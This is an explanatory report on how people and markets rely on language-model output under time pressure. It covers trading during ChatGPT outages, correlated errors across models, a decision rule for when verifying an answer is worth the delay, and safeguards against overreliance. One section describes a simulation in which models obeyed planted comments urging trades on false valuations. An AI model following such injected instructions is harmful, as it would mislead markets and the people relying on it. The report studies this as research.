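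In the working paper *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied retail investors and came to a less favourable conclusion. The paper covers 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and 2,340 companies whose shares retail investors trade actively. For each company, it compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages.

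Price impact also fell in this study, by about 15%, but Xiaoxue He treats the fall as an improvement because traders pay less when their trades move the price less. Retail investors often sell after a price has risen and buy after it has fallen, which gives other people someone to trade with. They did this more during ChatGPT outages, so using ChatGPT may have led them to do it less.

Later price movements can help decide between the two interpretations. The price should fall and stay down if people sell because they have learned something, but recover if they are overreacting. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall further in the few minutes after heavy retail selling, then recover over the next few days. This pattern weakened or reversed during outages, which supports overreaction, but most of these differences were only marginally statistically significant. The pattern did not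 appear for buying, and it was weaker for companies with plenty of recent news.

The two studies looked mainly at different investors, so ChatGPT could have both helped a fund analyst with a long filing and led retail investors to sell too hastily. It is too early to say whether it made trading better or worse overall.

### Why falling volume is not overreliance

Suppose two investors ask ChatGPT what a company's results mean. One checks the profit figure in the filing before buying shares, and the other buys as soon as she has read the answer. If neither trades during a ChatGPT outage, researchers can't tell from the exchange's records which of them would have checked the answer, or whether it would have been right.

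To identify overreliance, researchers would have to know what the model told each investor, whether it was true and what the investor did next. Cheng and colleagues could not see how investors used ChatGPT. Xiaoxue He acknowledges having no data on the questions people asked or the trades of individual accounts. The finding on AI sentiment is stronger evidence of reliance because it concerns which way people traded as well as how much. It doesn't establish overreliance, though, because an investor who follows an accurate reading isn't relying on it too much.

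We also can't learn from outages how people behave when the model works but they have no time to check its answers, because an outage stops careful uses as well as hasty ones. Some investors may have stopped trading during outages because they normally used ChatGPT to check decisions they had already made.

Researchers could measure overreliance directly by giving investors a company's results and a summary containing a known error, paying them according to how their trades turn out, and varying the deadline. Car buyers accepted wrong cargo figures from a language model, which suggests that many investors would miss such an error, though investors with money at stake might check more carefully.

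### Mistakes in reading financial text

A financial summary can mislead in ways that are hard to notice, even when each sentence is correct. For example, a model might correctly write that a company's profit rose 12%, when the whole increase came from selling a building and the company's product sales fell. An investor who checked the 12% against the filing would find it there and feel more confident. She would have to ask where the increase came from to find the problem.

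*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper for Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity using a simple question, a structured request, and a request to reason step by step. Recurring failures included misunderstandings of finance, mistakes carried over from one step to another, and outdated information. Predicting share prices is harder than summarising a document, so we can't infer from these failures how often summaries go wrong. But outdated information is especially dangerous when prices are moving, because an answer that uses yesterday's tariff rate may look sensible.

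*Bloated Disclosures* (2023), an often-cited paper on whether ChatGPT can help investors process financial information, is no longer good evidence that summaries help them, since its authors withdrew it in October 2025.

Models can also misread a signal that doesn't have its usual meaning. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave models coloured signals about whether a share was worth a lot or a little. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models acted correctly on both signals in 98.5% of decisions. When the researchers swapped the colours and explained the new meanings, this fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what the signals implied. Financial news often has an unusual meaning too. Weak employment figures, for instance, can push share prices up if investors expect the central bank to cut interest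 rates. A model might well misread such news for a similar reason, though the experiment did not test this.

In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written posts on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, and WallStreetBets, an unmoderated forum on Reddit. On Seeking Alpha, the posts helped prices absorb information. On WallStreetBets, people turned to AI when retail investors were buying heavily, and the posts increased trading that had little to do with the companies' value. The two sites attract different people, so editing may not fully explain the difference.

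### Could traders with similar models all move together?

Many traders using similar models could buy or sell at the same time without watching one another. For example, a hundred of them might paste the tariff headline into their models at 10:13, get much the same answer, and buy.

When many investors sell at once, the danger is greater because some of them trade with borrowed money. When prices fall, lenders may require these investors to sell, which pushes prices down further and forces others to sell. The Bank of England warns that widespread use of a few models or data sets could lead firms to take similar positions and make such a spiral worse. It also says that AI could help firms manage their risks well enough to avoid forced selling, and that investment products tailored to individual clients could make people's holdings less alike.

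Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates* notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and beyond, included market correlations among AI's potential dangers in its November 2024 report. Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank currently saw no risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets.

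#### Do models follow the crowd?

Economists often use "herding" narrowly, to mean that traders ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. Hansen and Lee tested for this in language models by repeating an earlier experiment, replacing the finance professionals with four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each trader received a private signal, right 70% of the time, about whether a share was worth 0 or 100. The trader could also see the price and what others had done.

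In one version of the experiment, the price responded slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd could sometimes be profitable. The researchers also ran this version with extra instructions to the models on how to maximise profit.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models | Models with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, good or bad | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
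| Followed the crowd whatever their signal | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Went against the crowd whatever their signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

(The remaining decisions include not trading and following only one of the two signals.)

Without the extra instructions, the models never followed the crowd, but the professionals rarely did either, so "AI herds less" overstates the difference. In a second version, where following one's own signal was always best, the models followed theirs 61.0% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for the professionals. But Llama 3 raised that average with 97.7%, and Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed their own signals less often than the professionals did.

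Not following the crowd also cost the models money. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that if its private signal were bad, the share would be worth 30 on average, and it would sell. This calculation left out the other traders' information, which was reflected in their trades. With that information included, the share was worth about 83 on average even with a bad signal, so the model should have bought.

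The extra instructions corrected this, raised the models' average expected payoff from 3.8 to about 15, and made crowd-following the most common behaviour. A financial firm would presumably want its model to make money, so the uninstructed models probably don't represent what firms would use.

*LLM Trading* (2025) also found that model traders in experimental markets behaved much more rationally than people. These results reduce the concern about bubbles in which people buy because everyone else is buying, but offer less reassurance about a hundred traders asking similar models about the same headline. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate private signal, while investors who all ask about the same news may not have different information to act on.

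#### When every model reads the same news

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested something closer to shared news. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations, set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, and compared what was left. This remaining behaviour was more alike among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the models' trades could remove only about half of the unexplained variation in a single model's trades, because the models had the rest in common.

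The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. If the link holds, using several providers may not help much. Lee reports that Cheng Qiang sees no reason to fear that an outage of one tool would shut down the market, because large institutions have competing tools. But Cheng also points out that different tools can make the same mistake.

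Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share, whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. When the models received an accurate value for the share, prices stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of model traders grew. Trading alike helped in this case because the models were all correct.

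In another version, every model also received eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

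This was a severe test, because the comments told the models what to do and were unanimous for a hundred rounds, which real news seldom is. The random traders couldn't read the comments, so the simulation doesn't show that people would have resisted them better. On 7 April 2025, people bought on a false headline without a model's help. The simulation does show that the same tendency to agree can make a market more or less accurate, depending on what the models read.

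#### Evidence from real trading

The outages let us look for this effect outside a simulation. Xiaoxue He measured how much of the movement in share prices a single common pattern could explain. Across the market, the figure was 17.0% at normal times and 11.4% when ChatGPT was down. Prices moved together less without ChatGPT, as we would expect if it had been giving many investors similar ideas.

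Investors in the same company's shares also seemed to disagree more during outages, judging by a measure that treats unusually high trading volume as a sign of disagreement. But Cheng and colleagues found that overall volume fell during outages. The studies cover different outages and adjust volume in different ways, which may explain the conflict, but the evidence on disagreement remains hard to interpret.

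The size of one effect is also hard to believe. The part of share-price volatility that came from the whole market was 27.5% lower during outages, though retail investors traded only about 6% less. Institutions may also have changed their behaviour when ChatGPT failed, or the outage hours may have happened to be calmer than the days before. With only 21 outages, a few calm afternoons could greatly change any market-wide measure.

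The number of investors using language models may matter as much as the models' quality. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* proposes that adoption first makes markets more efficient, because trades contain more information, and then less efficient as investors' shared errors grow. The paper also reports signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages, which fits the earlier, beneficial stage. Cheng Qiang similarly cautions that his own favourable results come from a time when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT. He told Lee that if 98% of a market followed one tool in the wrong direction, the other 2% might not be able to stop it.

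Time pressure would probably make traders' decisions more alike when they rely on the same summary. Two analysts with an afternoon to spare can each add what they know about the company and may reach different decisions, but they have little time to do that in two minutes. None of these studies varied how long traders had, so this is an inference.

Regulators would find it difficult to see such a change coming. The Financial Stability Board (2025) has suggested indicators for tracking how financial firms adopt AI and how much they depend on a few providers. It also said that market correlations are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce (Insurance Journal, *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms, including human oversight (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes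 report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). A human reviewer might catch a strange recommendation, but would find a sensible-looking one harder to question and could not see that many other firms had received it too.

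## When is checking a model's answer worth the delay?

Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision because the delay can do harm. A trader who stops to check a headline may miss the price, and an official who stops to check a road may leave people waiting in rising water. The decision depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how good the check is, and how much harm an error or the delay would do. A short calculation can combine these factors.

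### Deriving the rule

Suppose a language model reports that the north road is open, and the duty officer will send the buses if she believes it. The claim is right with probability p. Sending the buses gains G if the claim is right and loses L if it is wrong. Keeping them where they are counts as zero, so G and L measure how much better or worse things turn out than if she had done nothing. If she acts at once, her average result is

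pG − (1 − p)L.

She could instead radio a patrol and send the buses only if the patrol confirms that the road is open. The delay costs C whatever the patrol reports. The check catches a wrong claim with probability d and wrongly rejects a right one with probability f. She now gains G only if the claim is right and passes the check, and loses L only if it is wrong and passes anyway. Her average result is

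p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − C.

Subtracting the result of acting at once from the result of checking leaves

(1 − p)dL − pfG − C.

Checking is better when this is above zero, or in other words when

(1 − p)dL > C + pfG.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the loss from the delay plus the gains she gives up when the check rejects a true claim.

Let L be 1,000 points, d be 0.8 and f be 0. If the claim has a 95% chance of being right, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40, so the check is worth making if the delay loses fewer than 40 points. A reader who wrongly believes the chance is 99% will get 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8. If the delay loses 20 points, she will skip a check that would have saved 40 on average. Overconfidence therefore reduces checking even without a deadline. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read models' explanations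 were overconfident even though they had no deadline.

If a claim passes this check, the probability that it is right rises from 95% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 99%. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would then be worth only about 8 points. So someone who feels 99% sure before any check is acting as if she had already made the first one.

### Could the result change the decision?

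In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before acting. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, applied the idea to software that NASA's flight engineers used in the early 1990s to monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. The computer already had the sensor readings, but engineers needed time to review each extra one shown on the screen. Horvitz and Barry counted a reading as valuable only if it would change what the engineer did, and they subtracted the harm caused by the delay from that value.

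The officer can ask herself what she would do if the patrol contradicted the model. Suppose she is 99% sure of the claim, G is 200, and the patrol wrongly reports an open road as flooded 5% of the time. With d still at 0.8, the road would be open in 86% of the cases where the patrol reported it flooded. She should then send the buses whatever the patrol reports, so she gains nothing by calling. The rule gives the same answer, since 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 is less than 0.99 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.9 even if the call takes no time.

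She also has to compare checking with doing nothing. Doctors face this choice when they suspect a disease and can treat it, test for it or leave it alone. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the thresholds between these options, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced. In the officer's terms, acting without a check beats doing nothing only if p is above

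L / (L + G).

With L at 1,000 and G at 200, that is 83%. If f is 0 and the delay from a check loses her 10 points, she should ignore the claim when p is below about 53%, check it when p is between 53% and 99%, and act at once when p is higher. A longer delay raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one. Once the delay loses her more than about 133 points, this check isn't worth making at any value of p.

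The threshold for acting is lower when doing nothing is dangerous, because G is larger. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that inferred doctors' thresholds from their decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. With no further test available, doctors would treat stable patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain once its probability reached about 75% to 80%. The threshold was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and close to zero for an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis. Doing nothing is similarly dangerous for a town that will flood in ten minutes or a crew with a missile coming at them.

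The rule can also help the officer choose which claim to check if she has time for only one call. Suppose she is 90% sure that the road is open, and a mistake about it would mean a loss of 1,000 points. She is only 60% sure that the embankment caused the rise in the river, but a mistake about that would mean a loss of 100. If a call would catch either error 80% of the time, checking the road is worth 80 points and checking the cause is worth 32. She should ask about the road, even though she is surer of it.

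### Acting while checking

The officer may be able to send the buses at once and call them back if the patrol reports water. Let R be the cost of turning them round in time, and let f be 0. If she sends them first and checks while they are moving, an error that the patrol catches costs R instead of L. Checking before they leave is then better only if

(1 − p)dR > C.

If R is 100, holding the buses for the check is worth 4 points instead of 40, but only if the answer arrives before the buses reach the water. If the answer might come too late, she should include that risk in R.

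While she checks, she can also start the work that is the same whatever the answer. If loading the buses takes five minutes and the radio call takes three, the call doesn't delay the departure, and C falls to about zero. Starting early can be worthwhile even if it wastes some effort. Suppose the delay from checking would lose 60 points, more than the 40 points the check would gain. If loading the buses first wastes 5 points of effort but reduces the loss from delay to 10, the total loss is 15 and the check becomes worthwhile.

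Some pauses that look cautious can be dangerous. When a Shuttle engine developed a fault during a critical burn, the engineers could keep it running, stop it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Keeping it running could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to return to Earth.

The loss from delay may also jump suddenly instead of rising steadily. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines this loss as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action available later. That difference may be tiny for nine minutes and enormous in the tenth, when the road floods.

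Suppose the patrol has only a 50% chance of answering before the last moment when the buses can leave. With p at 0.95 and G at 200, sending the buses without checking is worth 140 points on average. If the officer tries to check but sends them at the last moment when she hears nothing, trying is worth half of 40, or 20, minus whatever is lost by waiting. If she keeps waiting past that moment, she gains 20 on average from the cases where the patrol answers but loses 70 from the cases where it doesn't. She should therefore decide before she calls when she will stop waiting. This calculation assumes that the patrol's silence isn't evidence either way, which would be wrong if the patrol might be silent because it is in the water.

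### An invented trade and an invented interception

A trader reads in a language model's analysis that a regulator has approved a company's new drug. If she buys shares at once, she will gain $20,000 if the report is true and lose $50,000 if it is false. Checking the regulator's website takes two minutes, catches 90% of false reports and never rejects a true one. Meanwhile, other buyers will take half of her possible gain, so the delay costs her $10,000 if the report is true and nothing if it is false.

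If the report is 90% likely to be true, checking prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $4,500 but costs an average of 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000, so she should buy without checking. If it is only 70% likely, checking prevents an average loss of $13,500 and costs $7,000, so she should check.

She could also buy first, then check the website and sell if the report is false. Suppose selling in time costs her only $2,000.

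| Average result | Report 90% likely to be true | Report 70% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without checking | $13,000 | −$1,000 |
| Check, then buy | $8,500 | $5,500 |
| Buy, then check | $17,320 | $11,960 |

Buying first is best in both cases, which may help explain how a false headline can move a market within a minute even if every trader behaves sensibly. But each trader is counting on selling before the others. If they all find the denial at the same time and selling costs $40,000, buying first at 70% is worth only $1,700, and checking first is better.

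A ship is different because it moves slowly and a mistaken boarding is hard to undo. In an invented case, a model reports a 90% chance that a cargo ship is carrying weapons parts. Stopping a real shipment gains 100 points, and boarding an innocent ship loses 1,000. Checking the original manifest takes two hours, catches 80% of errors and wrongly clears 10% of guilty ships.

Boarding without the check is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 points, which is worse than letting the ship go. Checking first, then boarding if the manifest supports the report, is worth 61 points minus whatever is lost to the delay. While the ship is thirty hours from port, a two-hour delay loses almost nothing. If the ship is an hour from port and the check can't finish in time, the commander should still let it pass, because boarding without the check is still worth −10.

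That conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure for L, because boarding without checking the report is a mistake for any L above 900. If a wrongful boarding could start a war and L were 10,000, even a report that had passed this check wouldn't justify boarding, and the commander would need better evidence.

### Why a second model is a weak check

A second language model can answer in seconds, so the delay does very little harm. The problem is d, the chance that the second model catches the first model's mistake.

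If two models are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no claims, such as whether the road is open, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1 / 82).

Suppose the second model is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first one is. Then both are wrong in 6% of all cases, each is wrong alone in another 4%, and both are right in the remaining 86%. They agree in 92% of cases, and the chance of error when they agree is 6 / 92, or 6.5%. That is lower than a single model's 10%, but more than five times what it would be if their errors were independent.

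| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Chance of error when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Chance of catching the first model's error (d) | 90% | 40% |

When the models disagree, the first model is wrong half the time in both columns. It therefore makes sense to call the patrol when they disagree, but their agreement is a poor reason to skip the call.

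The 60% is invented, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar overlap in current models' errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that models always fail together. The invented example has the same correlation, (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.56. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

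Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group of n models is worth, using the average error correlation ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the three leading models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models, with a correlation of about 0.21, provide as much as about 3.5 independent judges. The measure does not predict how accurate a group's majority vote will be. The task was also very different from judging reports about a flood, where models that read the same forty reports might share even more errors.

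*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. (This 60% measures something different from the 60% in the example.) *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

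Checking whether models agree works much better when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), several independently trained models solved the same problems. On 30 competition maths problems, choosing the answer they agreed on was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among one model's repeated attempts and 30.0% for having a single model score the attempts. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 14.3% of multiple-choice general-knowledge questions with ten options. A false rumour that many websites have copied is probably more like the multiple-choice questions, because it gives every model the same wrong answer.

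New evidence helps more than another opinion, but the benefit may be limited. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight model-written answers agreed. On three sets of questions, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones (roughly d) and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones (roughly f). If 15 of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, with d at 0.2 and f at 0.045, this check catches three wrong answers and overturns about four right ones. The check is worth making only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than losing a right one.

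People may give agreement more weight than it deserves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), agreement between an AI system's separate verdicts made people rely on the system more, although it did not indicate whether the system was right. Some participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said they grew more confident when ChatGPT repeated its answer. But people don't simply treat every source as independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analysed 315 workers' answers and rejected the idea that they completely ignored the overlap between their own knowledge and the AI's. These workers trusted the AI too little, even though it raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%.

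### When can an expert trust a quick judgement?

An experienced official may be able to check a claim without calling anyone. In the 1980s Gary Klein and colleagues studied fire commanders, who had no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of one plan, based on fires they had seen before, and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix the problem, they moved on to another plan.

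Checking a plan by imagining it being carried out takes seconds. The duty officer can check the model's explanation in a similar way, for example by asking herself whether the other gauge readings fit a broken embankment. She will catch more errors this way if she knows the river well.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, to find out when such intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions they agreed on. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighting usually meets both conditions, as does some nursing. The paper describes nurses who could tell that a newborn had a serious infection before blood tests showed it. Predicting the price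 of a single share meets neither condition, because any public information that could predict it should already be in the price.

Someone can meet these conditions for one part of a job and not for another. The officer may have learned over twenty years how the river behaves, but she has had no such practice with a model's summaries. She therefore has good reason to trust her feeling that the water is rising too fast for a small breach, but much less reason to trust her feeling that the summary is right. A trader who has seen hundreds of false headlines may be good at recognising one but unable to predict the share price. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists photo interpreters among the professionals who showed real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those who performed poorly despite their experience.

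Feeling sure is therefore a bad way to estimate p. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often comes from how well the evidence fits together, so people become too confident when the evidence is repetitive and weak. A coherent page that combines forty reports repeating two callers' guess could easily make a reader too confident.

### What if nobody knows the numbers?

One objection is that nobody in a crisis knows p, d or L. The officer can't put a number on the lives of a busload of people while the phone is ringing. Precise numbers might also make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

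Rough ranges are often enough, however. Suppose that each minute of delay loses between 1 and 3 points and a radio call takes two minutes, so the call loses at most 6. The officer thinks that the model has at least a 4% chance of being wrong, that the patrol would catch at least half of its errors, and that driving into the water would lose at least 500 points. Even with the lowest of these figures, the check saves an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 500 = 10 points, which is more than the delay loses. A patrol looking at a dry road is very unlikely to report a flood, so f hardly matters, and she should call. If the only possible check is a helicopter that will arrive after the water, she shouldn't wait for it, whatever p is. In less clear cases, the range for what the check saves may overlap the range for what the delay loses, and then the calculation won't show whether she should check.

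The 4% is a cautious minimum. It is roughly the error rate of the best chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested on BBC news, and a disputed claim about an embankment is more like a rumour than a published report.

People can also estimate in advance how much harm a delay would cause. For the Shuttle, Horvitz and Barry's group asked an expert how the risk of destroying an engine grew as a burn continued after a propellant failure. The engineers on duty then had a ranked list of actions and did not have to work out the risk during the fault.

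Calculated thresholds can be controversial even among experts. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations based on the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment suggest treating at a probability of about 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would want 20% to 50%. The doctors seemed to consider harm caused by treating worse than harm allowed by not treating. An official may likewise consider harm caused by sending a bus into floodwater worse than harm allowed by leaving people in their homes. De Rooij and colleagues recommend finding thresholds that doctors can agree on for their own circumstances. For officials, reaching such an agreement is much easier before a flood than during one.

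For example, a county could agree that buses start loading at once, that nobody sends them down a road the river can reach until someone has seen the road that night, and that the officer stops waiting for an answer after four minutes. She could follow these rules without estimating anything. The county would still have to decide what she should do when the four minutes run out, and that decision may be different for a road that floods every winter than for one that has never flooded.

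## Which safeguards work when there is little time?

Researchers have tested several safeguards meant to stop people from following a model's mistakes. Most help to some degree, but nearly all the participants could take as long as they liked. The main safeguard tested with a timer running was making people decide before they saw the model's advice, and it reduced overreliance. Many safeguards also make people reject correct advice, which can do as much harm in an emergency as accepting a mistake.

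### Deciding first

A duty officer who reads the page first may never think of another road. If she chooses a road before she reads it, a different recommendation on the page gives her a reason to look at the reports.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of this idea. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The results cover 199 people, who had no deadline.

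When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who were shown the suggestion at the start chose it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. Across the three slower designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the slower designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

Over all the meals, the slower designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% right compared with 56%). They helped when the AI was wrong, so they must have hurt a little when it was right. When the advice was correct, the published averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with the slower designs.

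The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second wait is a small part of ten minutes, but it would use up a third of the time for an air-defence crew with a missile 90 seconds away. The officer might not lose any time, because the model takes about a minute to write her page and she could meanwhile note which road she would choose based on what she already knows.

Swaroop and colleagues tested the same precaution under time pressure. In their experiment with alien patients, overreliance with the timers on was 44% among people who had to choose a medicine before seeing the advice, compared with 59% among those who saw it at the start, but choosing first took longer. Giving advice on only some patients may be a worse safeguard. Without the timers, people who got advice at the start on only some patients followed bad advice more often than people who got it on every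 patient, but with the timers there was no clear difference.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition program with 92.5% accuracy gave an answer for each pair. The researchers conclude that showing this advice separately can reduce overreliance but also increase underreliance. The experiments only partly support this conclusion, and participants worked at their own pace.

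In one experiment, 80 people saw the program's verdict only if they pressed a key, which they did for only about 27% of the pairs. They missed a lot of correct advice, and did slightly worse on the pairs that the program got right than when the verdict appeared automatically. When they asked for the verdict, they followed it more readily, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

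In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the verdict only if it disagreed with their answer. They also judged some pairs with the verdict on screen from the start.

| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed a wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the program's mistake unaided, so saw no verdict | – | 1.9% |
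| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

(The totals come from adding up the published shares.)

By the usual measures, answering before seeing the program's verdict reduced both overreliance and underreliance, a better result than the study's summary suggests. But the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, and people whose own answer matched the program's mistake got no warning. With those cases included, people agreed with the program's mistakes in 2.8% of decisions when they answered first and 2.1% when they saw its verdict from the start.

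The duty officer could easily have the same problem. She and the model may both choose the north road because of the same caller, and their agreement would make her more confident than if she had never guessed. Some people also cling to their first answer. When participants' first answer was wrong and the program correctly contradicted it, they kept it 41% of the time.

Steven Shaw, who ran the cognitive surrender experiments with Gideon Nave, told Dolan that people who want to protect their critical thinking should form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it. This advice is his judgement rather than a result of the experiments, which let people open the chatbot whenever they liked.

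### Marking the doubtful parts

Highlighting could save the officer time by showing her which parts of the page to check. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use a language model to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a third saw no colours. On the last pair, where the model tended to make a mistake, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

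The colours worked by making people ask again, mostly when they needed to. With colours, 15 of the 31 people who asked for the whole comparison in one question went on to ask a useful follow-up about the last pair, compared with 5 of 24 on the pair before, where the model was usually right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 people asked a useful follow-up about either pair. The extra questions took some time, and although people did not rate the tool significantly lower, none of them had a deadline.

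Asking again was unusually effective in this experiment because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, so a second question would usually bring the right figure. A model working from forty conflicting reports may repeat its mistake. The result shows that people notice a well-placed mark and act on it, but the officer would still need to ask someone other than the model.

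Highlighting did less well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which compared it with two other precautions. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers had deliberately made the advice wrong in many cases. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, saw it with uncertain words in red, or saw the reasoning without the final answer.

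The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words in red | Final answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Highlighting raised the rejection of bad advice by 18 percentage points and lowered the use of good advice by 14, though the second change could be due to chance. If both errors are equally harmful, highlighting is worthwhile only when at least 14/32, or about 44%, of the advice people disagree with is bad. If following bad advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, that threshold falls to about 7%. Highlighting could therefore be unhelpful in ordinary work but worthwhile when a mistake could send a bus into a flood.

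In Bo and colleagues' study, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and only on the logic questions. They made enough comparisons that this one result could be due to chance, and they acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a fixed warning. In Skitka's experiment, the on-screen prompt to verify made no reliable difference.

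None of the precautions significantly changed how many logic questions people got right in the end. People spent about as long on advice with the reminder as on plain advice, but significantly longer on advice with highlighting. They took longest when the final answer was left out, and on the jars only 67% then moved towards good advice at all, compared with 91% of people who saw plain advice. People had no deadline, and a hurried person would probably be even less willing to work out the missing answer.

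The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and that making advice harder to use reduces reliance on it without helping people tell good advice from bad. The figures fit the second claim better than the first, because the reminder changed people's behaviour on the logic questions.

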